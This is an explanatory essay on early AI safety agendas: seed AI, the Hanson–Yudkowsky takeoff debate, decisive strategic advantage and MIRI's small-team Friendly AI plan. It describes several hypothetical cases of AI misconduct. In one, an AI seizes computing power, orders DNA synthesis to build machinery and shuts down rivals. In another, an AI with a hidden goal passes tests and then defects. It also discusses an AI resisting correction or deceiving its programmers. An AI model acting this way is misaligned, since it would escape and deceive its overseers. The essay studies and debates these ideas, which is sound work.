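# Single-project seed AI and industry-wide progress in early AI safety agendas

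## What are the two pictures of how advanced AI arrives?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence, including systems far more capable than any that exist yet, from causing serious harm. Its early writers, who worked roughly between 2000 and 2016, had no advanced AI to study, so they had to imagine how it would arrive. Their choice of research problems depended partly on what they imagined. Two pictures recur in their work. In the single-project picture, one team's AI surpasses all its rivals before they can catch up. In the industry-wide picture, many developers' systems improve in parallel, each close behind the next.

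Some of these writers argued openly for one picture or the other. But the formal research agendas of 2014 and 2016 contain very little about how many organisations will build advanced AI, and many of the assumptions people now attribute to the agendas come from later commentators.

### Good's argument and seed AI

Much of the discussion starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition *Scientific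 American* includes when it quotes Good in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, laid the argument out as premises that a critic could deny one at a time. First, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and soon after that, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers took "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of motivation, or active prevention. The premises don't specify how many machines there will be or who will own them, so the argument applies equally to one laboratory or a hundred.

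The idea of a seed AI turned Good's argument into something a team might try to build. In the mailing-list post *Re: seed AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) took credit for the term and defined it as an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described it as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". A seed AI starts below human level and is meant to enter a feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes it better at finding the next one.

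Yudkowsky's 2002 paper explains why this loop would differ from earlier kinds of accelerating progress. Human culture has grown faster and faster because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains acquiring it have stayed much the same. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving because it would also improve the intelligence doing the improving.

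Yudkowsky did not expect the self-improvement loop to do much at first, because an AI with little intelligence can contribute little to its own design. It would begin by tuning small parts of itself against measures that the programmers supplied, and would be about as useful to them as an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Even in the last stage that Yudkowsky listed under human-driven development, where the AI and its programmers make roughly the same kind of improvements, the programmers are still better at it or have more time. The single-project picture therefore includes a long period of ordinary engineering before any explosive improvement.

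Whether the loop runs away depends on how much further improvement each improvement yields. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. In Fermi's reactor this number, *k*, reached 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. People had time to shut it down because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky notes that uranium proves nothing about minds, but the example shows that both the size of each return and the time it takes to arrive matter. An AI that must wait for new chip factories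 faces a longer delay than one that can rewrite its own software.

### Projects, leads and singletons

In this literature, a project is a team together with the AI it builds and controls. It may be a company, a government programme, a university group or a small nonprofit. A project's lead is its distance ahead of the next project, measured either in time or as a ratio of capability. When growth is fast, a short lead in time can be a large lead in capability. If two projects follow the same curve and capability doubles every *d* days, a lead of *t* days amounts to a ratio of 2^(*t*/*d*). A seven-day lead is therefore a capability advantage of a little over 1 per cent if doubling takes a year, but a factor of 128 if it takes a day.

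Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely a "decisive strategic advantage". The lead required depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have given its holder control of the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

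What came next might be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) had earlier defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic could each be one. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. One reason, unrelated to AI, was that over history people have organised themselves into larger and larger units, from bands to nation states to international bodies.

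A singleton can form without anyone having a decisive strategic advantage, and a project with such an advantage may choose not to use it to form one. Powerful AI also doesn't guarantee that anyone will have the advantage. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace observed that all the copies of an AI might together outperform the rest of humanity while different parties controlled different copies, and that technologies usually turn out this way.

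Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contrasts two pictures of how advanced AI arrives, "extremely local" and "extremely global" takeoff.

In the single-project picture, there are only a few leading projects, and they keep most of their research to themselves. Their designs differ so much that an improvement to one is of little use to another. One project makes a basic algorithmic advance and does not share it. Its AI begins to improve itself, and the gains come in a spike towards the end, so a rival that was a week behind can no longer catch up. The leading AI can shut down or restrict its competitors, and the result is a singleton.

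In the industry-wide picture, many projects build systems similar enough that they can trade code and algorithms with one another. Most of the improvement in any one system comes from outside it, through published research or the market. Developers earn more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to themselves, and those who fall behind catch up easily by using what others have already learned. The result is an industry with plenty of trade and no central coordinator.

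Yudkowsky presented the two pictures as extremes along several dimensions that can vary separately. He leaned towards the single-project picture, mainly because he expected large returns on self-improvement. But he had come to find industry-wide progress more plausible than before, partly because open-source chess programs had advanced faster once their developers shared algorithms. He also warned that the word "global" might mislead. Many AIs could trade with one another and leave humans out altogether, since people cannot copy a new algorithm into their own heads.

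### Speed and concentration

The two pictures differ in how many projects hold the power that results from advanced AI. This difference is easy to confuse with the one between fast and slow takeoff, which is about how long the change takes. Writers have described all four combinations of speed and concentration.

Most people associate the fast, concentrated case with Yudkowsky. In the 2013 paper's version, the first AI that can keep making itself more capable rewrites its software, or buys or steals much more computing power. It becomes able to predict how proteins fold, sends DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order (some deliver within seventy-two hours), and uses the products to build its own molecular machinery. All this happens before its makers' rivals can respond.

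A takeoff can also be both fast and spread across many AIs. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, predicted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a month to a year, compared with a couple of decades at recent growth rates. Yudkowsky called a scenario built on this prediction an "intelligence combustion". In this scenario, no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the total progress, and the change is gradual enough to give people some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed the underlying view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description as fair.

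The combination people most often overlook is slow progress concentrated in one project. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that it is possible in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, where "soft" means gradual. It might happen if one project grows faster than the others for a long time, as Grace's notes suggest. Suppose two firms start out equal, and one doubles its capability every year while the other takes two years. After a decade the first firm is 32 times as capable, without any sudden jump.

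Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) described a slow, spread-out arrival in which AIs make up a growing portion of the economy, and this strengthens the incentive to develop more of them and hand over more control. Sotala counted this among the ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans. The AIs would hold this advantage as a group, whereas Bostrom's term usually refers to one project's advantage over everybody else. Even in this scenario, an AI that has gradually gained power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

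How quickly AI advances and how concentrated that progress is in one project are separate questions, but an answer to one is evidence about the other. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, a faster takeoff widens the gap between projects, which also depends on factors such as how easily ideas spread and whether governments intervene. Hanson and Yudkowsky's central dispute was over how far that gap can grow.

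### The organisations and their agendas

Chalmers remarked in 2010 that academics had mostly ignored Good's argument and that the discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops. The workshops were run by the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in July 2000, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow. In an early notice that the Foresight Institute posted as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the Singularity Institute listed its subjects as seed AI, "Friendly AI" (AI whose goals are benevolent) and the Singularity, a loose name for the arrival of intelligence greater than ours. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.

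The Future of Humanity Institute was the academic counterpart, a research centre at Oxford University that Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The two organisations shared people and arguments. Hanson was a research associate at the Oxford institute, and MIRI published his exchanges with Yudkowsky as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.

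In 2016 a different group, made up of machine-learning researchers, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Several of them worked for companies that were building AI systems. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and John Schulman was at OpenAI, which was only months old. Paul Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford. Christiano had already written a short dissent for Grace's reading group, arguing that new technologies normally spread before a small group can use them to dominate.

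These groups mostly produced research agendas. An agenda lists unsolved problems, explains why they matter and why people can usefully start on them now, and tries to recruit others to the work. The Singularity Institute was open about this last aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). The paper proposed programmes ranging from AI designs with stable goals to international cooperation against an arms race, and said the institute was "too small to carry out all the needed research". The institute hoped to "seed" the work and steer scientists, graduate students and funders towards it.

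By 2014 the aim was narrower. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced a document by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein on technical problems that researchers could work on immediately, so that the harder task of building safe superintelligence would be easier later. The document also helped establish "alignment" as the field's main term. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The term is now usually used a little more broadly, for making an AI system of any capability level reliably pursue what its designers or users intend.

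An agenda of this kind is a bet about the future as well as a list of problems. Someone who expects one self-improving AI will want to know whether its goals survive a million rewrites of its own code. For someone who expects a crowded industry, it matters more whether a safe system can hold its own against a careless competitor's. The main documents, from the first plan to the rival agendas of 2016, are these:

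- January 2000: Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), a proposal to reach superhuman AI by way of an open-source AI industry, an idea the Singularity Institute dropped soon after its creation
- 2002: *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, with its account of seed AI
- 2005: Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?*
- 2008: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, which MIRI issued as a book five years later
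- 2010: *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*
- 2013: *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*
- December 2014: Soares and Fallenstein's agenda for MIRI, later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*
- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*
- July 2016: *Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a second MIRI agenda to run alongside the first
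- Late 2016: Christiano's essay *Prosaic AI Alignment*, on making AI safe if it comes from methods already in use

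## Why did the Singularity Institute plan for one small team to build it?

When Yudkowsky proposed an institute like the Singularity Institute in *The Plan to Singularity*, he thought that one team working alone would be too slow and that superhuman AI would need a whole industry behind it. By the spring of 2001 he had changed his mind because, he said, a seed AI now looked cheaper to build. He had a separate reason to want a small, careful team once he concluded that a superhuman AI would be benevolent only if its designers made it so.

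### From an AI industry to a private team

In 2000, Yudkowsky worried that a war fought with nanotechnology, machines that work at the scale of molecules, could destroy all life on Earth. He thought the best protection was a mind more intelligent than ours, and he set a deadline of 2010, preferably 2005, for building one before such weapons existed. He granted that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly, but he didn't think anyone could count on having until 2020.

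Yudkowsky expected a mind to take an enormous amount of original design and code, whereas earlier AI researchers had hoped that a few simple principles, with enough hardware or enough knowledge, would produce intelligence. He thought a lone team would use all its resources on a few simple algorithms and the tools to write them. The World Wide Web suggested a way round this, because small groups had written its core protocols and the rest of the world had supplied the content.

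The institute would therefore pay for a prototype of a core AI architecture, called Aicore, and publish the source code so that volunteers could test and improve it. Companies would adopt it to make software cheaper to write, at first using it as an intelligent debugger. Yudkowsky put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States, so he thought that savings on software could support an entire industry. That industry would contribute better code, new ideas and computing power to the project.

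Yudkowsky's model for the early stages was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could alter them, including the ones it used to find new heuristics. It designed fleets that won a national wargame tournament and came up with new layouts for computer chips. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and thought an architecture as good as Eurisko would be enough to get the industry going. It was a weak precedent, because Lenat had not released the source code, so nobody else could build on it, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the tournament victory.

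Even in this version, one project would take the last step. The institute would fund the final seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky had once planned to run it on many people's computers across the internet, but he gave that up, mainly because such a public project would invite protest and regulation. The industry's role was to save time. He wrote that, with unlimited time, an institute of a couple of dozen people could probably do the whole job.

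After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the document, writing that an AI industry might be unnecessary. The institute no longer planned to use open-source methods, and a private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. If building one proved harder than that, he wrote, the industry would still be a valid fallback.

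The Singularity Institute originally decided to rely on one small team because it greatly underestimated how much work a seed AI would take. Both target dates passed without one. The note contains no argument that open development is dangerous.

### Designing the goals of one system

The founders had also assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, as MIRI acknowledged in a 2024 account of its history. On that assumption, the priority was to build the AI quickly. MIRI says it turned to the alignment problem around 2003, but Yudkowsky was already treating benevolence as a design problem in June 2001.

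That month, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans. Because the definition covers AIs far beyond that level as well as those that have just reached it, it rules out many easy solutions. Designers can't rely on the AI being too stupid to escape or on its believing something false, because a self-improving AI will outgrow both. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold such an AI by force. Safety therefore had to come from what the AI wants.

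In the architecture that Yudkowsky proposed, Friendliness is the AI's only top-level goal. Everything else is a subgoal, which the AI values only because it predicts that pursuing it will serve Friendliness. For example, an AI that controls traffic sends cars down the left side of the road if it believes that this prevents accidents, and switches them to the right if the evidence changes. The AI's own survival and growing intelligence are also subgoals, so it has no separate reason to seek power.

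This leaves the danger that the programmers describe the top goal badly. An AI with a fixed goal would have a reason to resist correction, since a corrected version would do less to achieve the original goal. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat its description of the goal as a hypothesis about something outside itself, and the programmers' statements as evidence. If a programmer said "we got that wrong", the AI would then learn something about its real goal and have no reason to resist the change.

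The AI should also ask why the programmers said what they said. Some of their statements come from moral principles they would stand by, and others come from a typing error, a bad mood or a prejudice. An AI that can tell these causes apart can keep the principles and discard the mistakes. It should then examine its own design in the same way, since the process that produced it may have gone wrong. Yudkowsky's ideal was an AI that would act rightly even if all its programmers were mistaken about what was right, and would redesign itself if someone later found a better philosophy than theirs.

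He added rules called injunctions, which the AI would keep even when its own calculations favoured breaking them. If an AI calculates that it ought to deceive its programmers, for instance, it has more likely made a mistake than found a good reason for deceit.

This leaves open what the real goal is. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed a way for the AI to work it out from humanity. The paper starts with a person choosing between two boxes to get a diamond. The person picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which this person wants box B.

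The AI would extend this idea by predicting what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act only where these predicted wishes agreed. It would give a wish less weight if the prediction was uncertain, if the person's wishes contradicted one another, or if the result was so far from the person's present views that it would be hard to explain to them. Preventing an action would take less agreement than causing one. The procedure would be only a starting point, because people's extrapolated wishes might include replacing it.

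Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, makes most sense if one system is going to shape everyone's future. Whoever builds that system has to decide whose values it serves, and Yudkowsky did not want the programmers to impose their own. He also hoped people would have less reason to fight over who built the AI if every builder would give it the same instructions. But a small team would still be making moral choices for the world when it decided whose wishes to count, how to extrapolate them and how much agreement is enough.

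### Whose cooperation a plan needs

Yudkowsky set out the wider strategic argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes. The August 2006 draft divided the ways of failing at Friendly AI into two overlapping kinds (Yudkowsky, 2006). In a technical failure, the AI doesn't work the way its makers think it does. In a philosophical failure, the makers set out to build the wrong thing, so succeeding would help nobody. Yudkowsky thought one likely route to disaster was for researchers to keep adding working algorithms without a deep understanding of how they worked together, and trust that the result would be friendly.

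Yudkowsky also answered the objection that an AI able to rewrite its own code would break any constraint on it. He replied that being able to change one's motives is different from wanting to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't currently want people to die. An AI that cares about human welfare would have a similar reason not to remove that concern. It might still make a mistake while rewriting itself, and he suggested that it could guard against this by proving its changes correct, as engineers already do for computer chips.

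The chapter then sorts strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy needs everybody, so a single defector or small group can wreck it. A worldwide agreement never to build AI would be an example.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the countries of the United Nations.
- A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task.

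Yudkowsky dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable. He thought majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but take decades, enormous effort and some luck. He observed that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

Cost was not Yudkowsky's only reason. He thought a majoritarian strategy would be good enough for AI if no single AI could cause a global catastrophe at the start and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few bad ones. Researchers could then copy one another's successes, and laws could penalise the careless. He doubted that anyone could rely on the first condition, because an AI might become far more capable in a sudden jump. If the first AI to do so could overpower everyone else, the good behaviour of later ones would make no difference. Robin Hanson disputed this premise in their 2008 debate.

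The premise also creates a problem for the local strategy. A careful team doesn't need its rivals' consent, but it has to finish before them, and Yudkowsky was asking his team to do more work than they would. In the single-project picture, a team that finishes second may be too late to do the good it could still do if progress were gradual.

### The October 2013 conversation

By 2013 MIRI had softened its official mission. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, wrote in *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* that he and Yudkowsky had agreed on new wording for the bylaws. MIRI now existed to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary.

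That October the two men met Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, along with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who later helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In the transcript that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky begins by saying that civilisation doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own, and that he doesn't expect this to change. He therefore describes the mission as "just go do it." The strategy was to bring together people who could map out the theoretical problems in the way, and to find the money to pay them.

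He said the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but it did have to happen inside a project far more concerned with safety than any that existed. He had never had much hope of going to some other team thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe. Individual components could come from elsewhere, and he was basically happy to put a vision system trained by ordinary statistical learning into a Friendly AI. But he didn't think anyone could add the overall architecture afterwards, above all the parts that let the system modify itself. He again mentioned Eurisko, his model in 2000, as a rare example of a program made of mutating algorithms, and said he would be nervous about including such a program.

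Yudkowsky also did not trust testing to make up for a poor design. Suppose an AI has a hidden goal of making people smile, and at first the only way it can do this is to make them happy. It passes ten thousand tests. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and it stops making people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei objected that an AI with such a brittle grasp of things would probably break down long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understands the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers have misunderstood their AI.

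Karnofsky had arrived with questions about whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own Friendly AI or about producing research for anyone to use. He also asked whether its technical problems would be useful in either case, and whether it was attracting the right people. He thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and needed to become an academic field "like string theory", with a diverse community of brilliant people working on it. He also thought much of the work should wait, because researchers would learn more once they had advanced AI systems to experiment on.

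Yudkowsky said he would be much more enthusiastic about an open field if he could imagine a future in which everyone knows how to build a Friendly AI, but nobody had known how to build an ordinary one five years earlier. He estimated that specifying the AI's goals was about 10 per cent of the work. The other 90 per cent was building the rest of the AI so well that those goals survived its self-improvement. Publishing all of that would also reveal most of the instructions for a dangerous AI. He hadn't made this argument for a closed team in 2000, and it depends heavily on the 90 per cent estimate. If researchers can make an AI safer with methods that don't also make it more capable, they have much less reason for secrecy.

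Muehlhauser also asked how a nonprofit would build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an unfriendly one, an objection he called common and quite reasonable. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't really think in those terms, but looked at the problem and tried to pull resources towards it. This is a weak reply, because the whole local strategy depends on the answer.

He was more flexible about who should do the work. He said that if the US National Security Agency turned out to have a Friendly AI project far ahead of MIRI's, he would conclude that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on the problem. But he was pessimistic about academics. He thought people kept inventing theories of Friendly AI without trying to break them the way a computer-security expert would, and much of his strategy reflected the Foresight Institute's failure to interest academics in nanotechnology.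 Karnofsky thought that good researchers would be as critical in this field as in others once they took it seriously. *Concrete Problems*, published less than three years later with authors from Google Brain and OpenAI, is some evidence for Karnofsky's view.

Yudkowsky was just as harsh about his own early work. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "horrible", though better than what he saw others inventing, and said he had already set CEV aside because it was too difficult to attempt at that point.

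### Was the plan reasonable, and did it do harm?

MIRI later gave up hope of building a safe AI and turned to policy. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025), a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, recalled arguing as early as 2004 against MIRI's plan to build one. Dai thought the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time, and would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy.

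Dai's most serious argument is that a small team working quickly and in secret could not be confident that it had found every hidden flaw. Even in cryptography, which is simpler and much better understood than AI, researchers have published security proofs, let the whole field examine them, and discovered years later that one of the assumptions was false. So a sensible team would never launch its AI, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that did launch would be reckless.

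Dai's 2013 post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* had also pointed to the poor record of past attempts to solve philosophical problems, and concluded that a Friendly AI team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to all the ones it would face. The 2025 post adds that MIRI was relying on its own theory of what morality is. Its remaining objections, about legitimacy, are that the plan's success would have given a few people the power to alter or destroy the world, and that most of humanity, had it known, would not have trusted them with it.

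Some replies questioned whether this had been MIRI's plan. Oliver Habryka, who had spent years around MIRI's researchers, remembered them trying to solve the technical problem, build a public field and help decision-makers think more clearly. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled discussions of using a more limited AI for one decisive act, such as destroying the world's advanced computer chips, but wasn't sure to what extent MIRI intended to do this itself.

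The evidence is clearer for the earlier years. Another participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* transcribed a video, online since 2011, in which Yudkowsky says that his job is to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He says, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Dai originally described the plan as building an AI "to take over the world", but changed the wording to "world-altering" after the discussion.

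Others defended the plan as the least bad option. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, said he had always understood the argument for it to be that every other plan was even worse, so listing its faults could not refute it. One reply added that a large international project would probably have much the same faults. It too would have to settle moral questions, would miss hidden problems and would put a few people in a position to seize power.

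As for recklessness, Carl Shulman, who worked with Yudkowsky at the institute, had argued years earlier that a small team would find it easier to stop, and that this was one of the main reasons to have one. Habryka thought MIRI's history supported this, since MIRI did a lot of confidential research, saw that it wasn't going to work, and changed course. This is a fair point about MIRI's willingness to give up on a design that plainly fell short, but it doesn't answer Dai's argument about checking, which concerns a design that its makers wrongly believe is right.

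Dai proposed instead using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more exceptionally intelligent people, and delaying AI until they were old enough to work on it. One critic replied that today's geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, so more of them might bring about the same result sooner. Yudkowsky had also considered enhancing human intelligence. He wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer, and that if a better technique existed, "I may switch jobs".

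Dai argues that the plan did harm by encouraging others to join the race. Shane Legg first came across the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai also names OpenAI, and argues that the plan made it much harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention.

The critics answered that this confuses the decision to try to build a Friendly AI with the decision to tell the world how important superhuman AI would be. The talk and the introduction were part of the second decision. DeepMind pursued a very different kind of research, and one critic doubted that its founders had ever seen MIRI as a competitor. The same critic accepted that the publicity had probably brought advanced AI closer, while also helping to create the field of alignment. The evidence in the exchange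 supports this narrower claim better than Dai's, because nobody gave an example of someone who started building AI to beat MIRI to it.

The plan may also have discouraged work on other approaches. Justin Shovelain once circulated a paper arguing that people should enhance human intelligence before building AI. He told Dai about two dozen or so readers, most of whom agreed or nearly agreed. Dai suspects that little came of the proposal partly because Yudkowsky insisted on building Friendly AI directly, but has no direct evidence. Another participant remembered several recent conversations about the lack of money and talent for human enhancement, in which the other person had assumed that MIRI was already working on it.

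## What would let one project pull far ahead of all the others?

Yudkowsky's plan for a small, careful team made sense only if the first AI to jump ahead could overpower everyone else. In late 2008, he and Hanson debated whether it could on the blog they then shared. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson expected it to come first from emulations, which are computer copies of real human brains, while Yudkowsky thought programmers were more likely to write it directly.

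Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most over the chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent.

### Hanson's toolmakers

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Toolmakers use tools themselves, so improving one kind of tool can help improve another, which may in turn help improve the first. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another unusually well. It plans to spend millions putting them through this cycle in private, and to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history had been large and lasting enough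 to change the growth rate of the world economy.

He then gave the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed them to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, along with email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and had a skilled team working on it for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

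Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Building a useful tool takes a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. One team can have the key insights first, but it can't easily come up with all the small ones by itself.

Hanson also argued that the gap between the best competitor and the rest tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when the first to seize a resource can hold it easily. The gap tends to be small when competitors buy from one another, follow common standards and can see what the others are doing. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers. Hanson attributed this difference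 mainly to information leaking far more easily by then.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. He wrote that competitors with very different designs will differ more in performance. An AI might also take over poorly defended computers on the internet and defend them against other AIs, which could then not use that computing power. He gave most weight to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's mouse helps an engineer work faster but does not improve the engineer's brain.

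Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why AIs would build on their successes any more than human teams with tools do.

The two men disagreed partly because they drew on different kinds of evidence. Hanson used the economics of growth. He saw a few rare transitions, to animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had brought a faster rate of growth, and he expected the next one to do the same. Yudkowsky objected to extending a trend past a change in its cause. Computer chips had improved at a steady rate for decades, but human engineers had designed all of them. If the engineers thought a million times faster, the chips should improve faster too, whatever the historical trend. Hanson replied that he already allowed a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would break. He wanted to know why the change should come from a single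 machine.

An argument that progress will speed up does not by itself show that one project will pull far ahead. If every laboratory has engineers who think a million times faster, every laboratory speeds up.

Yudkowsky's best answer in the early posts was an analogy to the origin of life. Before the first molecule that could copy itself, a successful star did nothing to make the next star better. The copying molecule changed this because some of its copies contained errors, and a few of those copies were better at copying themselves. Yudkowsky argued that the amount of material mattered very little compared with the search for better designs. If someone had replaced all the tons of early life with a few dozen modern cells, evolution would have jumped forward by billions of years, and the lost mass would have grown back after a few easy doublings. In the same way, a project with very few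 resources might overtake the world if its AI was much better at finding improvements.

In the later post "Hard Takeoff", he also argued that gradual growth would be a coincidence, because a self-improving AI would either run out of improvements or improve explosively unless its returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

Hanson wasn't persuaded by Yudkowsky's claim, which he described in *Foom Debate, Again* as saying that a cheap, unnoticed AI in a basement could become able to take over the world in something like a weekend. His 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) posted, describes a small team that finds one big innovation in AI architecture, which quickly leads to several related ones. Together these make its AI better than the rest of the world combined at theft or at innovation. In nine years of AI research, Hanson had never seen one reasonable choice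 of architecture make a huge difference compared with another. He had more hope for Cyc, a vast collection of hand-entered common-sense knowledge, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says Yudkowsky's low opinion of it now looks "obviously right".

When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Hanson objected that the whole world already uses software to help it write better software. He asked how the leading project could get ahead if this feedback is nearly as strong outside it as inside. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and will involve iron and coal, and picturing a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

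Both men's examples have a weakness. Engelbart's tools never improved the minds doing the work, so we can learn little from his failure about an AI that can improve its own mind. In Yudkowsky's examples, the losers had no way to copy the winner. Chimpanzees couldn't read a paper on the human brain or hire someone who understood it, whereas a company that is behind in AI can read a rival's papers and hire its researchers.

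### Bostrom's comparison of two lengths of time

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether the leading project would finish its takeoff before the next project began its own. The answer depends on how far apart the projects are and how long a takeoff lasts. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

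To estimate the gap between projects, Bostrom looked at past technology races, such as those for nuclear weapons and rockets, in which rivals were typically months or years apart. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If AI projects are a few months apart and a takeoff lasts a few days, the leader will have finished before anyone else begins. If a takeoff lasts thirty years, many projects will be going through it at once. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, so he expected one project to gain a decisive strategic advantage unless projects collaborated extensively beforehand.

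The weak point of this argument is that the gap may change during the takeoff. Bostrom defined a "crossover" as the point after which an AI's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. Katja Grace pointed out that if most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast. One project can pull away quickly only after its crossover, and only if its rivals haven't reached theirs.

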